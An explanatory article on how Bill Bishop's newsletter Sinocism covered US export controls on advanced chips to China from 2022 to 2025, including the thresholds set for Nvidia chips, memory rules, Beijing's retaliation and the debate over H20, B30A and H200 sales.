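# Sinocism's coverage of US semiconductor export controls on China

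## What is Sinocism, and what did the US chip controls restrict?

Sinocism is a subscription newsletter about Chinese politics and policy, published four times a week. Bill Bishop, an American former media executive who spent a decade in Beijing, writes it in Washington. It regularly covers the American effort to keep the most capable computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, is in charge of that effort. Its rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 are the background to Bishop's commentary.

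The newsletter began as a side project. Bishop had co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in 1997 and moved to Beijing in 2005, where he helped start a game studio that closed in 2009. He then started a blog about stories on the Chinese internet that English-language media were missing. The Chinese government blocked it after a few months and Bishop switched to email, according to Substack, the newsletter platform that has carried Sinocism since October 2017. Substack dates the launch to 2011, but *The original Substacker* (Turvill, 2021), an interview in the trade magazine Press Gazette, dates the first emails to 2012.

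Substack described the first 30,000 subscribers as mostly diplomats, policymakers, people in finance, journalists and academics. Bishop now claims nearly 400,000 readers on the newsletter's subscription page, *Get smarter about China*. Most presumably read for free, since he told Turvill in 2021 that a single-digit percentage of roughly 90,000 subscribers paid, or fewer than 9,000 people. A paid subscription now costs $20 a month or $218 a year. When Bishop began charging in 2017, he promised to keep a free weekly edition but warned that it would not be as deep or broad as the paid one.

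An issue of Sinocism opens with a numbered summary of the day's main items. Each item contains some mix of Bishop's own comment, a passage from another outlet's reporting and a translated official text, often with the original Chinese. Bishop (2025), *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, the issue of 28 August, is a typical example. Its first item covers the quarterly results of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which had sold none of its H20 chips to customers in China. Bishop quotes the figures, then adds a Financial Times story about Chinese officials taking offence at the American sales pitch and a paragraph from President Xi Jinping's April remarks on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Nvidia had mentioned an unnamed buyer outside China, and Bishop asks his subscribers, "anyone know who it is?" Later in the issue, he reproduces parts of a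 government plan for spreading AI through the economy, in Chinese and English.

In the newsletter, Bishop mostly interprets what reporters have found and what Chinese authorities have published, and he writes little about the chips themselves. The second item of the same issue relays another Financial Times report, that Chinese factories would soon make many more 7-nanometre chips. Bishop remarks that these are far behind Nvidia's best and wonders whether they will be good enough for officials to push Nvidia out. He gives no figures for speed, memory or the share of usable chips per wafer. He has never advertised technical analysis of this kind. The subscription page promises "occasional original reporting", and he described himself to Turvill as an "analyst, commentator and meta-editor".

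Bishop shares more of his own opinions on Sharp China, a weekly podcast hosted by Andrew Sharp that started in 2022. Sinocism produces it jointly with Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology newsletter. Thompson wrote at the launch that he had always hoped for more of Bishop's own views on the news. The podcast is mainly for subscribers to either newsletter.

### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools

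The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first set of rules on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and certain chipmaking equipment. BIS announced a "presumption of denial" for most applications, which in practice meant a ban. It also claimed authority over many chips made abroad, because foreign factories use American tools and software, and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a list of organisations to which US exports require a licence.

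The US based the equipment limits on generations of manufacturing technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), listed them as 16 or 14 nanometres and below for logic chips (processors), 18 nanometres and below for DRAM (a computer's working memory), and 128 layers or more for NAND (memory that stores files). Chinese plants producing at those levels lost access to a much wider range of American tools than other plants did. Americans also needed a licence to help these plants, which mattered because the machines need constant servicing by the firms that sell them.

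BIS said the rule's purpose was military, arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. But the rule contained no exemption for Chinese civilian buyers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Since Chinese policy was to make commercial technology available to the army, the Biden administration gave up trying to tell civilian and military customers apart. CSIS also read the package as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. The rule's text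 partly supports this reading, since BIS wrote that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself run against US interests.

### Four Nvidia chips against the limits

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. The first was a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions (TOPS), by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach that score with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits, so the often-repeated limit of "300" holds only at 16 bits. The second condition was an interconnect, the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Large AI models run on many chips at once, so a fast link distinguishes chips meant for data centres and allowed BIS to avoid restricting game consoles.

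Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

16 × 312 = 4,992

That is just over 4,800, and the chip's link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then released the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processor and score but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. That was too slow to meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell the chip without a licence. The next-generation H800 likewise combined the computing power of the H100, about three times that of the A100, with the slower link. The slower link makes training less efficient when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can work around part of the problem.

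The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole a year later, in October, by replacing the old chip test with a simpler one that had no interconnect condition. A score of at least 4,800, now called "total processing performance", was enough by itself to require a licence, so the rule covered the A800 and H800.

The new test also used performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This was meant to stop designers splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones, each scoring under 4,800, and selling the customer more of them. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. The A800 would also have narrowly exceeded this limit, since its score of 4,992 divided by its area of 826 square millimetres is about 6.04. Below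 these limits, BIS set a milder tier in which the seller had to notify the agency before selling. That tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's answer was the H20. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank on trade policy, calls it a deliberately stripped-down H100. The figures usually given for it are 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimetres:

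16 × 148 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Both results are just too low for even the milder tier. Because interconnect bandwidth was no longer a criterion, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100.

| Chip | Computing score | Link between chips (GB/s) | 2022 chip test | 2023 chip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
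| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries, to make it harder to route chips through them, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS said it was worried that a Chinese firm could set up servers abroad and train its models there. It also defended its practice of acting quickly, writing that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Revising the limits took longer, which allowed the H800 to be sold for nearly seven months before the government stopped it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls.

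### Why memory mattered, and the rules of December 2024

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic power, but IFP put it 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference, which means running an already trained model. The H20's advantage comes from its memory, which neither chip test measured. The 2022 interconnect condition excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory.

A language model writes a piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20, which reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, can read them all about 57 times a second. The most common version of the H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read them about 48 times. That makes the H20 about 19 per cent faster at this task, close to IFP's figure of 20 per cent. The H100's extra arithmetic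 units are mostly idle in this kind of work because data doesn't reach them fast enough.

The H20 loses its advantage over the H100 when a data centre answers many users in one batch. Each reading of the parameters then serves all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again and the H100 is faster. The H100 is also faster at processing long prompts and at most training, where IFP concedes the H20 is not particularly fast. But the export limit was designed around training and allowed the H20, which is very good at inference, and inference had become a larger part of AI development by 2025. Developers use it to generate training data and to let a model try out answers during reinforcement learning, and newer "reasoning" models use much more computing on each reply.

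High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, makes this speed possible. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce it in quantity. The 2022 and 2023 rules had restricted finished AI processors but, apart from some minor provisions, not HBM sold separately. A Chinese company could therefore design its own processor and buy the memory abroad. Huawei did this for its Ascend chips, buying the memory mostly from Samsung.

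On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted HBM for China as a whole. According to CSIS, the ban covers memory above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which leaves only a type first sold in 2016, and only for buyers who do not put it into AI chips. BIS also restricted tools for stacking memory and tools that help a factory draw finer patterns with older lithography machines, a method SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had been using to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. It added another 140 organisations to the Entity List because Chinese manufacturers had been buying American equipment through shell companies and partners. The aim had not changed since 2022, but the controls now targeted the parts China might use to build its own substitutes.

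Two things weakened the memory ban. News of it leaked nearly six months early, and IFP estimates that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The ban also exempted HBM already mounted on a processor, covering it only as a separate component. The H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM, therefore stayed on sale until the US government restricted that chip in April 2025.

### What is open to read

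Most Sinocism issues are behind a paywall, and the length of the free opening varies widely. The issue of 28 August 2025 is free through three items. *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks* (Bishop, 2025), from 12 December, is free through six, including his comments on sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip. But *Tibet 60th anniversary ceremony; US-EU trade framework and the PRC* (Bishop, 2025), from 22 August, cuts off inside its first item, so non-subscribers see the headline "Nvidia's H20 China mess" but none of the text under it. The show notes for Bishop's podcast *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*, recorded on 15 November 2023, weeks after the second set of rules, list the topics but none of the arguments. Such a headline is evidence that Bishop covered a subject on a given day, but not of what he thought about it. A subject's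 absence from the free text is only weak evidence that he didn't cover it, because the free text favours whatever he put at the top.

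## How did Sinocism report the rules and Beijing's replies?

Bishop first commented on the October 2022 rules on the Monday after BIS published them, in Sinocism's *Covid cases rising as People's Daily calls for patience with Dynamic zero-Covid*. He listed them fourth that day, after Covid, two Communist Party meetings and a television series celebrating Xi's decade in power. He wrote that the rules looked "extremely damaging" to Chinese technology firms "if they are fully implemented", and he saw "no turning back" in the US-China technology war.

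The 20th Party Congress, where Xi was about to begin a third term as leader, opened the following Sunday. The Diplomat (2022) wrote that Beijing had probably taken the timing as an additional insult. Bishop doubted that anyone in Washington had planned the timing and attributed it to bureaucratic jostling, but he thought it was very useful to Xi. Xi had been telling the Party for years that China must make its own "chokehold" technologies, meaning the ones a foreign supplier could cut off, and he could now point to the US rules as evidence.

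### A muted reply in 2022

Two days later, Bishop (2022) wrote in *Plenum communique and Party Congress chatter; Response to US semiconductor decoupling* that Beijing's response had been "quite muted", even though foreign companies were already pulling staff out of Chinese chip plants and ending support. He thought officials were too busy with the Party Congress to respond and would do so afterwards. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* likewise found almost no response and offered the same explanation. In private, however, China's industry ministry called chip companies to emergency meetings that month to assess the damage and promise support, according to ICAS (2022), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations.

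Bishop then went through the ways China might retaliate and found problems with most of them. Punishing Apple would hurt the Chinese economy, since so much of Apple's manufacturing is there. Boeing made sense as a target, but China was already punishing it. That left rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China mines and refines far more of them than any other country, and Bishop wrote, "I would not be surprised to see rare earths weaponized."

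In May 2019, during Donald Trump's first trade war, Xi visited a rare-earth company in Jiangxi province, and Bishop told his readers that it looked like a signal that China might restrict exports. Official media ran a series of articles on the idea, but no restrictions followed. In 2022, Bishop called the 2019 threats empty and added that cutting off exports would also alarm countries China had no quarrel with. Even so, he didn't think Beijing could get away with empty threats again, and wrote that "at some point Xi has to respond much more forcefully." China appeared to have respected American limits on what it sold to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and from Beijing's point of view the US had punished it anyway.

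On 18 October, Bishop (2022), in *Party Congress; Period of Strategic Opportunity; Taiwan; EU-China*, compared Xi's report to the Party Congress with the one from 2017. The earlier report had described China as still being in "an important period of strategic opportunity", a phrase that had appeared in some form in four Congress reports in a row. Xi now spoke of opportunities existing alongside risks and challenges, and told the Party to prepare for "dangerous storms". Bishop gave the worsening relationship with the United States as the main reason for the change. He doesn't mention chips in the free part of the issue, and a Congress report takes many months to draft, so the rules of 7 October can hardly have caused the new wording, although they fit it very well.

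Non-subscribers can read little else from that month. The free openings of *People’s Leader 人民领袖; Diplomacy in the New Era; “CCP Inc.” in Europe* (Bishop, 2022), from 20 October, and *20th Party Congress; Economic data; Stocks; US indictments and Huawei* (Bishop, 2022), from 24 October, cover Xi's titles and the new leadership and stop before any discussion of the controls. Bishop and Sharp discussed the controls that week in a Sinocism podcast episode, *Early Takeaways from Party Congress and Implications of the Chip Ban*, but only the show notes are free.

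After the Congress, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, complained about the new export controls to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They spoke by telephone on 31 October at Blinken's request, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks with U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2022). Wang said the controls seriously violated free-trade principles and "must be corrected", as Taipei Times (2022) reported from the ministry's statement, but he announced no countermeasure.

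A few days later, Bishop discussed the rules on Sinocism's podcast with Chris Johnson, a consultant and former senior China analyst at the CIA. Johnson said the Chinese leadership would see them as effectively "a declaration of economic war". Bishop was a little more restrained, but agreed that the rules targeted China's core technological ambitions and would look aggressive to Beijing. He worried that people in Washington, where the mood was very hawkish, did not realize how much Chinese thinking had shifted.

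Bishop and Johnson differed slightly over what would count as a reply. Bishop expected retaliation. He called China's earlier sanctions on individual Americans "kind of a joke" and thought Beijing was preparing something "more substantive". Johnson thought the real response was already in Xi's report to the Congress, in the plan to make China's economy harder to hurt, and that analysts who kept waiting for retaliation against Apple or Tesla were missing it. He called this a "fortress economy" and added that Xi had presumably wanted it all along, but hostile acts by the US let him build it faster.

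On that last point, Bishop said that each side saw the other act and then reacted, and that he could see nothing to slow the process down. At the end of the conversation he complained that the US government had no theory of how the contest would leave it better off. This criticism is more serious than a complaint about one rule, but it is a little unfair to the officials responsible. They did have a theory, which was that a large lead in computing was worth having even if it made China hostile.

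Johnson was more accurate about retaliation for the first half year. Beijing's first substantial countermeasure came in May 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, the American memory company. That July the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's own export controls, announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics, would require licences. Beijing did therefore make the more substantive response Bishop had anticipated, starting with a company and two metals he had not named.

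### Huawei's phone and the 2023 update

On 29 August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The US had spent four years trying to cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in charge of the controls, was visiting China that week. Bishop called the release an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", according to *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023), an issue of ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter on Chinese technology.

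Schneider agreed with him, arguing that state media would never have celebrated the phone as they did if Beijing had not approved of the release or had worried about upsetting relations. CSIS quotes some of that coverage, including an editorial line that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". But Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone ‘incredibly disturbing’*, wrote that the company had unveiled the phone quietly and that the overlap with the visit was a coincidence.

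The editorials show that Beijing was happy to use the phone once it was out. They are weaker evidence that anyone had arranged the date, because state media could have publicized a coincidence just as loudly. Schneider also suggested that Huawei might have hurried the launch for commercial reasons, to persuade the government, which had a new $40 billion chip fund to spend, not to give up on the most advanced manufacturing. Bishop's description, "orchestrated", is plausible, but the public evidence cannot prove it.

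If it was a snub, it risked prompting tighter controls. Schneider recalled that reports in the summer of 2022 of an earlier 7-nanometre chip from SMIC had helped push through that October's controls. Raimondo told a Senate committee in early October 2023 that the news about Huawei's chip was "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the rules.

BIS updated the controls on 17 October. Bishop (2023) covered the update that day in *Belt and Road Forum; US updates semiconductor controls; Cheng Lei speaks*, placing it second, after a summit in Beijing. He began, "As expected, Nvidia appears to be the biggest loser", and the free text ends a few words later, as he mentions the chips Nvidia had modified so it could keep selling to China. He evidently meant the A800 and H800. Both now needed a licence, so his assessment was sound at the time, although Nvidia soon had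 the H20 ready to replace them.

### Complaints about enforcement

By the summer of 2024, Bishop was more worried about whether the controls were working than about how Beijing would react to them. In *July loan data disappoints; PBoC worried about bonds; PRC-Philippines*, dated 14 August, Bishop (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was preparing an AI chip to match Nvidia's H100, which the US had banned from China. He also cited reports in The New York Times and The Information on how smugglers bought restricted Nvidia chips and delivered them to Chinese customers, some of whom, Bishop wrote, Nvidia must know about. He blamed the Commerce Department, asking, "Why even have these controls if you don't intend to really enforce them?"

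The smuggling stories were backed by solid research. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, worked with the Times and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Two years later, enforcement had still not stopped the smuggling. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) described chips still being diverted, using only six months of government records. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in those records, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

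Bishop should have been more cautious about the Huawei story, because the comparison with the H100 came from Huawei's own pitch to customers. He also thought Huawei would keep making surprising progress unless Washington forced the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict sales and servicing to Huawei and SMIC. He assumed the problem was foreign machinery in Chinese factories, but a large part of it turned out to be in Taiwan.

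The chip in the Journal's story was the Ascend 910C. Huawei makes it by packaging together two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, while the older 910B has one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found that SMIC had struggled to get production going and that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Suppose that every one of them had been a 910C:

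2 × (507,000 + 805,000) = 2,624,000 dies

Even on that assumption, the Taiwanese stock would have covered two years of production, before allowing for any dies spoiled in assembly. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of an earlier American rule, so the orders had to come through someone else, and catching them meant checking customers. Bishop was right that enforcement was failing, but the tighter rules on Dutch and Japanese machines that he emphasised would not have stopped the biggest leak.

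Personal Learnings' *Sinocism*, an online index of the newsletter with machine-written summaries, lists an issue of 22 October 2024 with "Huawei and TSMC" in its headline. According to the summary, Bill Bishop, the newsletter's author, looked closely at whether intermediaries had passed the Taiwanese company's chips to Huawei.

In August, Bishop had also predicted more chip restrictions, probably by 7 October, the second anniversary of the original rules. In early September, BIS added controls on some chipmaking equipment and on technology for the newest type of transistor, in a wider rule that also covered quantum computers. The large package followed on 2 December, eight weeks after the date he had predicted.

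### The Ascend guidance and a legal bind

The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, most countries faced caps, and China and a few others remained barred from buying them. According to the same index, Bishop's headline on 9 January, a few days before BIS published the rule, included "AI chip restrictions".

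The rule never took effect. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, and at the same time BIS issued guidance that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law. BIS argued that Huawei had probably designed or produced the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence. The dies from TSMC made this more plausible. US export law forbids people to buy, use or service a product if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it, so the guidance put every potential customer on notice, inside and outside China.

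On 21 May Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*, wrote that the Ascend guidance had "really hit a PRC pain point". Wang Yi had complained to the president of the Asia Society about an attempt at "a complete blockade on China's chips". MOFCOM issued its second statement on the guidance that day. Most of it was familiar language about bullying and protectionism, but it ended by warning that any organisation or individual that carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would have to bear the consequences.

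Bishop saw that companies could now face conflicting American and Chinese laws. A firm that used Ascend chips risked breaking American law. If the firm then cooperated with the US government or gave it information, it risked breaking Chinese law. He thought the choice might be easy for Chinese firms, which could use the chips at home and ignore Washington. Ascend chips had become a much riskier purchase for everyone else.

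A data-centre operator in Malaysia that also does business in China risks American penalties if it buys Ascend chips. If it announces that it is turning Huawei down because of the guidance, MOFCOM could accuse it of implementing a foreign sanction. Bishop mentioned only cooperation with the US government, but the ministry's wording allows this broader reading. The operator's safest course is to buy from Nvidia and say that it preferred the price or the software, which Beijing could not easily disprove. China's threat therefore exposes companies to punishment for openly obeying the US, but does little to win Huawei customers abroad.

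Huawei had few foreign sales to lose at that point. Bishop wrote that for the next few years China would be unable to make enough AI chips even for its own market. He linked the anger to Chinese leaders' hopes of later offering AI to developing countries.

He also asked whether Beijing would use the guidance as a pretext to reopen the trade truce the two governments had reached in Geneva earlier in May. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, MOFCOM accused Washington of undermining the Geneva agreement. Its examples included the guidance on AI chips, a halt to sales of chip-design software and the cancellation of Chinese students' visas.

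### Rare earths, three years on

On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS issued its rules on memory and chipmaking tools, MOFCOM stepped up China's mineral restrictions by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. None of the three is a rare earth. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, in reply to Trump's tariffs rather than the chip controls. In the 21 May issue, Bishop was still waiting to find out whether China had agreed in Geneva to lift the restrictions, as the American side believed, and what Trump's officials would do if it had not.

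The retaliation Bishop had imagined in October 2022 came almost exactly three years later. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by organisations on it. Ten days later, MOFCOM announced much broader rare-earth controls. It copied the American method of claiming authority over foreign chips made with American tools, and applied its controls to products made abroad that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would also review case by case any exports meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, close to the line BIS had drawn in 2022. As Bishop had predicted, the controls worried other countries too, and the European Union protested along with the United States.

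Beijing's reply also worked. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the US suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended the new rare-earth controls. This was the first American concession on export controls in trade talks with China, unless one counts two earlier cases. In 2018, while the two countries were negotiating over tariffs, Trump lifted a ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken US sanctions. In July 2025 his administration withdrew restrictions on chip-design software as part of a bargain that included rare earths. But the ZTE ban was a penalty on one company, and the software restrictions were a few weeks old and had been imposed during the same trade dispute.

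The ownership rule was only a month old, but BIS had written it to address the longstanding problem of shell companies, which officials had to find and list one by one. The rule would have required sellers to check who owned their customers. In August 2024, Bishop had accused the Commerce Department of neglecting this kind of enforcement. Washington suspended the rule for a year to maintain its supply of rare earths.

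## Did Beijing turn down Nvidia's chips as policy, or to get better ones?

In the second half of 2025, Washington was easing some of its controls while Chinese officials told companies not to buy the newly permitted Nvidia chips. Bishop first read this as policy, because Xi wanted Chinese AI to run on Chinese chips. He also recognized that Beijing might be refusing weak chips to get stronger ones, and in August 2025 he proposed a test to tell which it was. The US never sold China the chip that the test required. It offered the H200 instead, and Beijing let in a small share of what Washington had approved. Neither of Bishop's explanations fully accounts for that outcome.

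### Xi's instructions to the Politburo

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the company's resulting write-off at $5.5 billion. *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arrived in Beijing on 17 April.

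Eight days later the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these meetings China's top leaders hear an expert on a chosen subject, and the general secretary states his priorities. Xi called for concentrating resources on high-end chips and basic software to build an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Sinocism published a full translation, and Bishop wrote that this passage was more bad news for Nvidia and more good news for Huawei. He concluded that the US and China had reached "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, no matter how much Washington eased its controls.

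The rest of Bishop's argument, from August and September, is that in China "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences." After such a clear signal from the top, he expected ministries and industries to move faster than outsiders thought they could. He accepted that many Chinese companies wanted the best technology and did not want to depend on Huawei. But he pointed out that Alibaba had not wanted to go through a regulatory "meat grinder," and tutoring companies had not wanted the government to destroy their industry. Regulators had stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's finance affiliate in 2020, and the next year Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.

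These examples show that Xi could force companies to give up Nvidia, but they are weaker evidence that he had decided to. Closing the tutoring companies did little harm to anything the state valued. A shortage of good chips would slow down Chinese AI, which Xi said in the same speech he wanted to spread through the whole economy. He also admitted that China still had weaknesses in key technologies, and he gave no date for doing without foreign technology. The US had just cut off the H20 when he spoke, so China had almost no Nvidia AI chips left to refuse. The speech is good evidence of a long-term aim, but it doesn't settle what Chinese companies could buy in the meantime.

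### Lutnick's "addicted" remark

In July the administration reversed itself and said it would license the H20. The free show notes for that week's episode of Sinocism's *Sharp China* podcast call this "a win-win deal for Nvidia and the PRC". They also list the question of whether China's rare-earth leverage would bring more concessions, but they don't include Bishop's answer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the US was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A stack is the chips, system software and development tools people use to build and run AI models. Developers have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software before running them on Huawei's chips, which takes time and money. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei also loses customers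 who would help it find and fix faults in its software.

At the end of July the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "backdoors" that might let someone track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. The Financial Times then reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's comments insulting. On 22 August Bishop ran a subheading on a report that Nvidia had ordered a halt to H20 production, and on 28 August he covered Nvidia's announcement that it had sold no H20s to China that quarter. Nvidia's finance chief still thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" were resolved.

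Bishop thought Lutnick had strengthened people who already wanted to rip "the Nvidia band-aid off": the security services, parts of the bureaucracy, and companies such as Huawei and SMIC that stood to gain from indigenization, the policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology. Bishop called the hope of keeping China addicted to Nvidia another variant of the "China Fantasy". The phrase is the title of a 2007 book by the journalist James Mann, who attacked the belief that trade would gradually make China's political system more liberal.

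Both ideas assume that commercial ties will shape the Chinese leadership's choices. Bishop thinks the leadership decides first and companies adjust. On that view, an American plan to make China dependent gives Xi a reason to end the dependence, especially when a cabinet secretary describes the plan on television. Huang made the same case more politely, arguing that American technology should become the world's standard. Bishop thought this argument might help Huang with Trump but called it "anathema" to Xi.

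Chinese commentary on the later H200 offer supports Bishop. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of that debate, found commentators claiming that Beijing had seen through the strategy and saw the chip as an attempt to make China dependent again. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* quotes one who would accept purchases only if every order sped up China's own technological progress. But Lutnick's wording probably added only a little to their distrust, because the US had already shown Chinese buyers how suddenly their supply could stop by withdrawing the H20 in April and restoring it in July.

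### Bishop's test

Nvidia wanted permission to sell China a modified chip from Blackwell, its newest generation. On 28 August Bishop said he would be proved wrong if Trump approved the chip and Chinese companies bought it in bulk, because that would mean the resistance to the H20 had been "more of a ploy" to get the better one. If officials still discouraged purchases, he said, it would be hard to see how Nvidia's sales to China could recover.

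This was a fair test because it gave China something worth buying. Refusing an H20 reveals little if Huawei can make a similar chip, and in September Chinese regulators apparently decided that it could. Bishop (2025), in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, cited a Financial Times report that the CAC had told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip modified to meet the US limits, and to cancel their orders. Officials had summoned Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers to compare their products with Nvidia's China chips, and concluded that the Chinese products were as good or better. Bishop asked why, in that case, the authorities would want companies to spend their money on an American supplier.

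He thought Beijing might have decided against all Nvidia AI chips, or only against the "hobbled ones" that Chinese products could replace. It might also be holding out for the modified Blackwell and for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. Any trade deal would probably include large Chinese purchases, and he thought the promise of a massive chip order could help sway Trump.

By late October the modified chip had a name, the B30A, and Trump told reporters that it would be on the agenda when he met Xi in South Korea. Bishop (2025), in *Xi-Trump meeting; US to sell Nvidia B30A chips to China?*, recommended the Institute for Progress's case against selling it. The institute calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times over the export limit. The two multiples differ because the H20's own score of 2,368 was already above 1,600, the lowest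 score at which the 2023 rule could require a licence:

12 × 2,368 ≈ 28,400

18 × 1,600 = 28,800

Huawei did not expect to have a chip in this class until the end of 2028 at the earliest, so a large Chinese purchase would have made obvious sense if Beijing was willing to buy from Nvidia at all.

Bishop had also become less sure of his August reading. He wrote that neither he nor anyone he had spoken to knew the answer, but that if he had to bet, he would put the odds of a ploy "slightly higher" than those of a full closure. He did not say why his view had changed. The approaching summit made a bargain easier to imagine, but he had no new evidence about what Beijing wanted.

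Trump did not approve the B30A. The Institute for Progress quotes him as saying that the US would not let anybody else have the most advanced chips. In November, Quartz's *Nvidia isn't going back to China anytime soon, CEO signals* quoted Huang as saying that there were "no active discussions" about sales and that Nvidia was not planning to ship anything to China. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

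### The H200 offer

On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would take 25 per cent. The H200 is the best chip in Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. It has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its computing score is almost seven times the H20's and a little over half the B30A's. Hopper chips were still in heavy use that December, when the Institute for Progress counted 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters as running mainly on them.

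The White House had said that the chips would go to China only after a "security inspection" in the United States, which Bishop thought was probably a charade. American law forbids taxes on exports, so the government would bring the chips in from Taiwan, charge its 25 per cent as an import tariff and send them on to China. He saw no other need for an inspection, and he warned that the more paranoid parts of the Chinese system might assume the Americans were using it to insert backdoors. If the National Security Agency inspected the chips, China might buy "fewer chips than Nvidia hopes". He was doubting the size of the orders, and evidently did not assume that China would refuse the chips altogether.

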